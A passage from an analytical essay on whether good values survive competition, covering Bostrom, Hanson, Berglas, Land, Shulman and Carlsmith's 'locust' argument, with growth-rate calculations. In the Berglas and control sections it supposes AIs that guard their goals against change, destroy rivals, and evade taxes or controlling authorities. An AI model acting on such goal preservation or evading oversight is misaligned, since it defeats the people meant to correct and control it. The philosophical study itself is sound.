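Bostrom's remedy is to change what selection rewards, for example by taxing agents that only expand and subsidising those that flourish. The policy would have to apply everywhere, because agents that only expand would multiply in any region without it. So he thinks it would require a "singleton", his term for a single decision-making authority at the highest level, which could be a world government or a set of rules that everyone enforced. Bostrom assumes that a world without flourishing beings would be a loss, rather than deriving this from selection, and uses the facts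 about competition to work out what might prevent such a world.

### Hanson's case for values that last

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expects much of what Bostrom does but recommends nearly the opposite. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), he argues that selection favours creatures that behave as if they had accurate beliefs and wanted many descendants, at least in the environments where they evolved. People who dislike where this leads could try to stop it with a strong government over the whole civilisation, but Hanson thinks the drawbacks are too great. Such a government would work only until it met expanding aliens, and he expects a civilisation that clung to its old values in a changing universe to decay.

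Since about 2023, Hanson has applied this thinking to human culture. The subtitle of *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, an interview, summarises his argument as "humanity's superpower is cultural evolution, and we broke it". *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes his view that humanity's great advantage is natural selection among behaviours that people copy from one another. This keeps working only if cultures are varied enough and under enough pressure, relative to how fast their surroundings and their own habits change. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a summary of a talk he gave in 2024, reports why he thinks these conditions have failed. There are far fewer cultures than there were a few centuries ago, most change now happens inside them, and famine and war destroy them much less often. Meanwhile activists, whom modern people treat as heroes,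 keep pushing cultures in directions that have little to do with survival.

(Drift here means any change that selection doesn't steer, including change that people bring about on purpose, and not only change by chance.)

Falling birth rates are Hanson's main example. He has often pointed to the Amish, who number roughly 400,000 in the United States and double about every twenty years. At that rate, they would outnumber the country's present population in about two centuries. This should at least worry a modern liberal who expects her outlook to shape the distant future.

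In *Join We Meta Adaptionists*, Hanson divides every decision into values and beliefs about facts, and describes himself as an adaptionist about values. He writes that biological adaption became his main priority once he came to suspect serious maladaptive drift. His bridge premise is that when we choose which values our culture should promote, we should give most weight to whether they can sustain themselves against rivals, because values that can't will be replaced.

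Hanson lists adaption among his values, so he isn't claiming to deduce a value from biology. But it is odd for learning a fact to change what someone values most, unless the fact bears on something they already cared about. The most likely candidate is a wish for our civilisation, or our descendants, to go on having influence. On that reading, adaption is a means to that influence, and the argument is sensible. Someone who wants people to be speaking Welsh in three hundred years has reason to favour a Welsh-speaking community that raises children and teaches them the language, even if she personally prefers a community of childless poets.

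The argument is much weaker when the value we would give up is the one we wanted to save. Suppose the dwindling helpers stopped caring about strangers and spent everything on copies. Their lineage would survive, but strangers would be no better off than if it had died out. An agent that values its lineage's survival for its own sake may still make this change, but one that cares about strangers has no reason to, since it can help some of them for as long as it lasts if it keeps its values.

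Making adaption the top priority also gives little guidance to people who can choose the environment. If a company must choose between fining its agents for errors and charging them for tokens, it will get well-adapted agents either way. Hanson's view has the same limitation when applied to whatever comes after humanity, as in his interview with Daniel Faggella, *A Successor Must be Adaptive*. If a successor must be adaptive to be worth having, we can rule out those that would soon collapse, but we still can't tell which of two flourishing successors to prefer.

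Hanson could answer that nobody chooses the environment for long. In an addendum to *On Evolved Values*, he allows that there may be several stable outcomes, and that in some of them maximising reproduction might also serve other things we want. But he doubts that anyone could maintain the right conditions, and adds that the outcome might drift towards other values. This considerably narrows his disagreement with Bostrom, because Bostrom's taxes and subsidies are meant to maintain such conditions.

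### Does competition leave only one goal?

Some writers go further than Hanson and claim that competition will eventually leave survival or growth as the only thing any agent ultimately wants. They use this claim to argue against Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so that a superintelligence could devote itself to making paper clips.

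In the LessWrong post *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, Anthony Berglas imagines several superintelligences that all want paper clips. An error leaves one of them wanting only to exist. Since it no longer wastes anything on paper clips, it gradually displaces the rest. Berglas compares giving an AI any other goal to balancing a pencil on its point, because the pencil may stand for a while but will eventually fall and not get up again. In his view every agent has one "super goal", to exist. An apple tree, for example, makes apples only because people look after trees that do.

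The philosopher Nick Land, whose writing also influenced effective accelerationism, had argued along similar lines in a 2013 blog post, *Against Orthogonality*. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had pointed out that agents with almost any final goal would want to preserve themselves, acquire resources and become more capable, because doing so would help them achieve it. Land claims that these drives are the only real purposes. He thinks the apparent final goals in nature are useful drives that have grown out of proportion. He adds that an intelligence that uses itself to improve itself will beat one that works towards anything else, so competition will select for intelligence that pursues more intelligence.

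Neither argument counts against the orthogonality thesis as Bostrom states it, because the thesis is about which minds are possible. Berglas's own story begins with several superintelligences that want paper clips. If such minds could not exist, selection would have nothing to remove. He and Land can only hope to show that most combinations of intelligence and goals won't last, though that would still matter a great deal.

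Even as a claim about what lasts, "every agent's goal is to exist" confuses carrying out adaptations with pursuing fitness. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued in the early 1990s that organisms do only the former. A reed warbler feeds whatever gapes at it from the nest, because in the past this usually fed its young, and it keeps doing so even when the nest contains a cuckoo several times its size. A bird that understood what was happening, and whose ultimate goal was the survival of its genes, would stop. The apple tree and the RNA molecules in the test tube have no goals in the sense that matters for the orthogonality thesis.

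The distinction shows that a creature's selected traits needn't amount to a desire for fitness, but it leaves open whether such a desire can evolve. In a 2021 post, Hanson points out that humans can think very abstractly but have not yet abstracted their values in the same way. He expects that descendants who evolve for long enough, whether biological or artificial, will want more descendants directly. This is a serious reply because an agent that understood what selection rewards could adjust to a new environment without waiting for a new habit to evolve, while a fixed habit works well as long as circumstances stay the same.

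But an agent doesn't have to want fitness for its own sake to pursue it intelligently. One of Berglas's readers objects that an AI that wanted paper clips would see the danger Berglas describes. It would guard its goal against change and destroy potential rivals while they were still weak, because that would lead to more paper clips in the end. Berglas replies that even a single dominant AI would contain competing parts, as when a better theorem prover displaces a worse one. It would, but the AI would choose the theorem prover that helped it make paper clips, just as a breeder selects for the traits the breeder wants. Competition among the AI's tools therefore wouldn't necessarily change the purpose they serve.

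Another reader raises a more basic worry. An AI that makes paper clips has to divide its resources between clips and growth, while its rival can put everything into growth.

### What one per cent costs

Suppose that a lineage of pure growers puts everything into expansion and grows by 10% in each period. A lineage of spenders starts at the same size and could grow equally fast, but it uses 1% of its growth for other ends, such as helping strangers or writing music, and so grows by 9.9%. In each period its size relative to the growers is multiplied by 1.099/1.10, or about 0.99909. The effect is invisible at first. After 1,000 periods,

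(1.099/1.10)^1,000 ≈ 0.40

so the spenders are about 40% of the growers' size. After 10,000 periods the same calculation gives 0.00011, roughly a ten-thousandth.

This is why people who think about very long periods worry about small inefficiencies. Such a modest hobby would have no noticeable effect on a lineage's share of a market that lasts a decade, but over 10,000 periods the lineage loses almost its entire share.

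Like the helpers, though, the spenders do not shrink in absolute terms. If each agent weighed one gram and both lineages began with a single agent, the growers would outweigh the Earth after about 671 periods and the spenders only seven periods later. Both would run out of material long before 1,000 periods. If expansion stopped then and each side kept what it had, the spenders would be about 54% of the growers' size, which would not be a disaster for them.

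The larger figures therefore require selection to continue after expansion ends, with agents replacing one another within a fixed total. In a population limited to a million, about 112 spenders would remain after 10,000 periods, and bad luck could easily eliminate them. Whether a small disadvantage leads to a somewhat smaller share or to near extinction depends mostly on whether a lineage can keep what it already has.

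### The patient altruist

The calculation assumes that the spenders spend as they go. In *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, a 2012 blog post, Carl Shulman argued that a patient enough altruist can instead put everything into growth while the race lasts and do good with the proceeds afterwards. Until then it grows exactly as fast as an agent that cares only about growth, so selection can't favour that agent over the altruist.

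Waiting also leaves a lineage with far more resources after making the same contribution to other ends. Over 1,000 periods, everything the spenders devote to those ends adds up to about 1% of their final size. A lineage of savers that had grown at the full 10% would by then be about two and a half times as large as the spenders, so it could match their entire contribution at once with 0.4% of what it owned.

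So a growth race eliminates impatience, but doesn't by itself eliminate concern for others. A unit saved grows to 1.1 units in one period, so an agent that wants to help others has reason to save only if it values help one period later at least 91% as much as help now. An agent that discounts the future more heavily will spend early and fall behind, whether it wants to help others or make paper clips.

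Some kinds of concern also can't wait. A drowning man gains nothing from a rescue fund that opens in a thousand years. Shulman's strategy suits a utilitarian who wants to do as much good as possible and doesn't mind who receives it, but not a nurse who has promised to look after a particular patient. Nor does it help an agent whose values forbid harming others during the race, for example by taking a hospital's processors, because the agent has to observe those limits while it competes.

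The savers must also still care about strangers when the time comes. Until then, this concern doesn't affect their behavior, so it can decay by chance, like the neutral facts in Hintze's experiment. If one copy in 10,000 lost the concern in each period, about 90% of the savers would still have it after 1,000 periods, but only 37% after 10,000. The savers could check their copies for such errors, but checking uses resources that the growers would put into expansion. An outsider who watched the savers for the first 999 periods couldn't tell them from agents that wanted only to grow.

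### Rivals that only want to burn

In his talk *Can Goodness Compete?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks when the patient strategy works. He first sets aside whether humans can compete as workers. He thinks they can't in the long run, but human values could still direct the work of far more capable AIs, just as parents' concern for their children directs the work of a security guard they hire. He also sets aside the difficulty of getting an AI to pursue good values. Even if engineers solved that problem, the values themselves might be a handicap.

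Carlsmith then separates two problems that he thinks people often confuse. The first is competition that leaves everyone worse off by their own standards. Two countries with huge arsenals might both prefer that each had a small one, and rival civilisations might waste vast resources racing to colonise space when all of them would rather go slowly. These cases are hard to resolve in practice, but everyone involved has a reason to want an agreement.

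The other problem arises when good values are at a disadvantage even without such waste. The AI researcher Paul Christiano coined the term "strategy-stealing assumption" for the idea that good values are not a disadvantage, because an agent that holds them can copy whatever strategy its rivals use and differ only in what it does with the resources it gains. Shulman's patient altruist is an example. Carlsmith's counterexample is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible.

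Suppose a locust reaches a new galaxy and can burn all of it to travel to the next one slightly faster. An altruist that did the same would destroy what it was saving for. An agent that wanted paper clips would face the same problem, so it and the altruist could agree not to burn galaxies. The locust won't agree, because it wants to burn them. If burning raises the locust's growth per period from 10% to 10.1%, the patient altruist falls to about 40% of the locust's size after 1,000 periods, almost the same decline as the spenders had.

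He lists other ways in which the assumption could fail. A rival might be willing to lie and steal. The most competitive methods might involve suffering that a good agent would refuse to cause. An agent that looked after human beings would have to defend their vulnerable bodies. An agent that didn't mind what its successors valued wouldn't need to use resources to keep their values from changing, and one that never stopped to reflect might win races while making mistakes by its own standards.

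Carlsmith admits to a questioner that the example is slightly unfair, since he gets to choose the rival that his altruist can't match. There may be no locusts, and it might be enough to prevent that one kind of agent. But he thinks competition pushes agents some way towards being like locusts, because those that come to value growth or power for its own sake may gain an advantage. (He reports Land's view as being that capitalism is already moving in this direction.)

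How much the locusts would win depends on whether a latecomer can take resources from whoever got there first. If everyone could defend what they held and expansion ended after 671 periods, the altruist would still have about 35% of the total. A commenter on the transcript thinks defence is roughly 80% likely to be easier than attack in space, and so puts the expected loss from ignoring locusts at about 20% of the future's value. These figures are guesses, and Carlsmith is surprised by how confidently people make them.

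Carlsmith is also less sure than Bostrom that a world shaped by unlimited competition would be empty. Locusts would have to build spaceships and outwit one another, so they would be highly intelligent, and consciousness may come with any mind that models itself and its surroundings. Their world might contain a changing variety of forms instead of endless copies of one thing. He suggests that we might feel about it as we now feel about nature, and those feelings vary widely from person to person. He still thinks such a world is likely enough to be terrible that we have a reason not to let it happen by default.

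### The price of control

The remedy for locusts is to stop anyone from creating them or to keep them from growing powerful. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require a good deal of this, but he openly acknowledges how frightening it is, comparing it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. An authority powerful enough to prevent dangerous values from spreading could also enforce its own mistakes, and people who ask for control tend to imagine a version they would like, though they may get a different one.

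The growth rates in the example differ so little that the control might be light. A 1% tax on the pure growers' growth would lower their rate to 9.9% and remove their advantage over the spenders. Rewards could have the same effect, as Lo and Zhao found with regular payments to AI systems that help humans. But the tax has to reach everyone for as long as selection continues. If one agent in a thousand escapes it and keeps growing at 10%, its descendants will make up half the population after about 7,600 periods.

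A tax on a locust is harder to sustain, because the locust will spend whatever it has left on evading the tax. The authorities are also subject to selection. If inspectors who take bribes can pay for more copies of themselves than honest ones can, the inspectorate will change in the same way as the population it was meant to control.

Hanson's warning about rot has some merit here. An authority that forbids all change will be helpless when something happens that it didn't foresee, and a civilisation that can't defend itself won't preserve its values either. But Hanson also objects that the influence of a civilisation under such an authority would decline relative to its potential. People who care about music and the welfare of strangers might live there happily and never miss the extra influence. The decline is a loss only if influence is worth having for its own sake, or if they need it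 to protect something else. Carlsmith doesn't share Hanson's confidence that we will meet aliens, because he thinks life may be very rare.

### Mistaken, costly or in need of protection

"This value loses under selection" can lead people to three different conclusions, and they need different support.

Facts about growth rates don't imply that a value is mistaken, even when combined with facts about what an agent wants. Suppose an agent wants above all to hold whatever values will be most common in 1,000 periods, and concern for strangers will be rare by then. The agent has reason to stop caring about strangers, but it has not discovered that strangers don't matter, just as a politician who changes sides to win an election hasn't discovered that his old party was wrong. The fact that a concern can't last also doesn't make it pointless now. A doctor is right to treat her patients even though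 they will all die eventually.

Another conclusion is that an agent gives something up by holding the value. This does follow if a larger lineage would serve the agent's other aims. By spending as it goes, such an agent gives up about 60% of the size its lineage could have had after 1,000 periods. That is a reason to look for a way to serve the same end with less sacrifice, such as waiting, as Shulman advises. It is not always a reason to give up the end, because people knowingly make sacrifices for things they value. An agent that cares only about the strangers in front of it, and not about how many descendants it has, loses nothing that matters to it.

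The remaining conclusion, that the value needs institutions to protect it, requires an aim and further facts. The agent must want the value to go on having influence. The value must be unable to survive by simpler means, such as patience or dealing mainly with others who share it, and the institution must be able to protect it without causing something worse. If all this is true, the agent has good reason to support a tax on growth or a ban on creating locusts. Bostrom's argument has this form, and so does Hanson's when he treats adaptation as a means, although Bostrom would change the environment and Hanson would change the value.

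Such conclusions depend on whose aims we start with. The same growth rates, correctly understood by both sides, give the spenders a reason to support the tax and the growers a reason to evade it.
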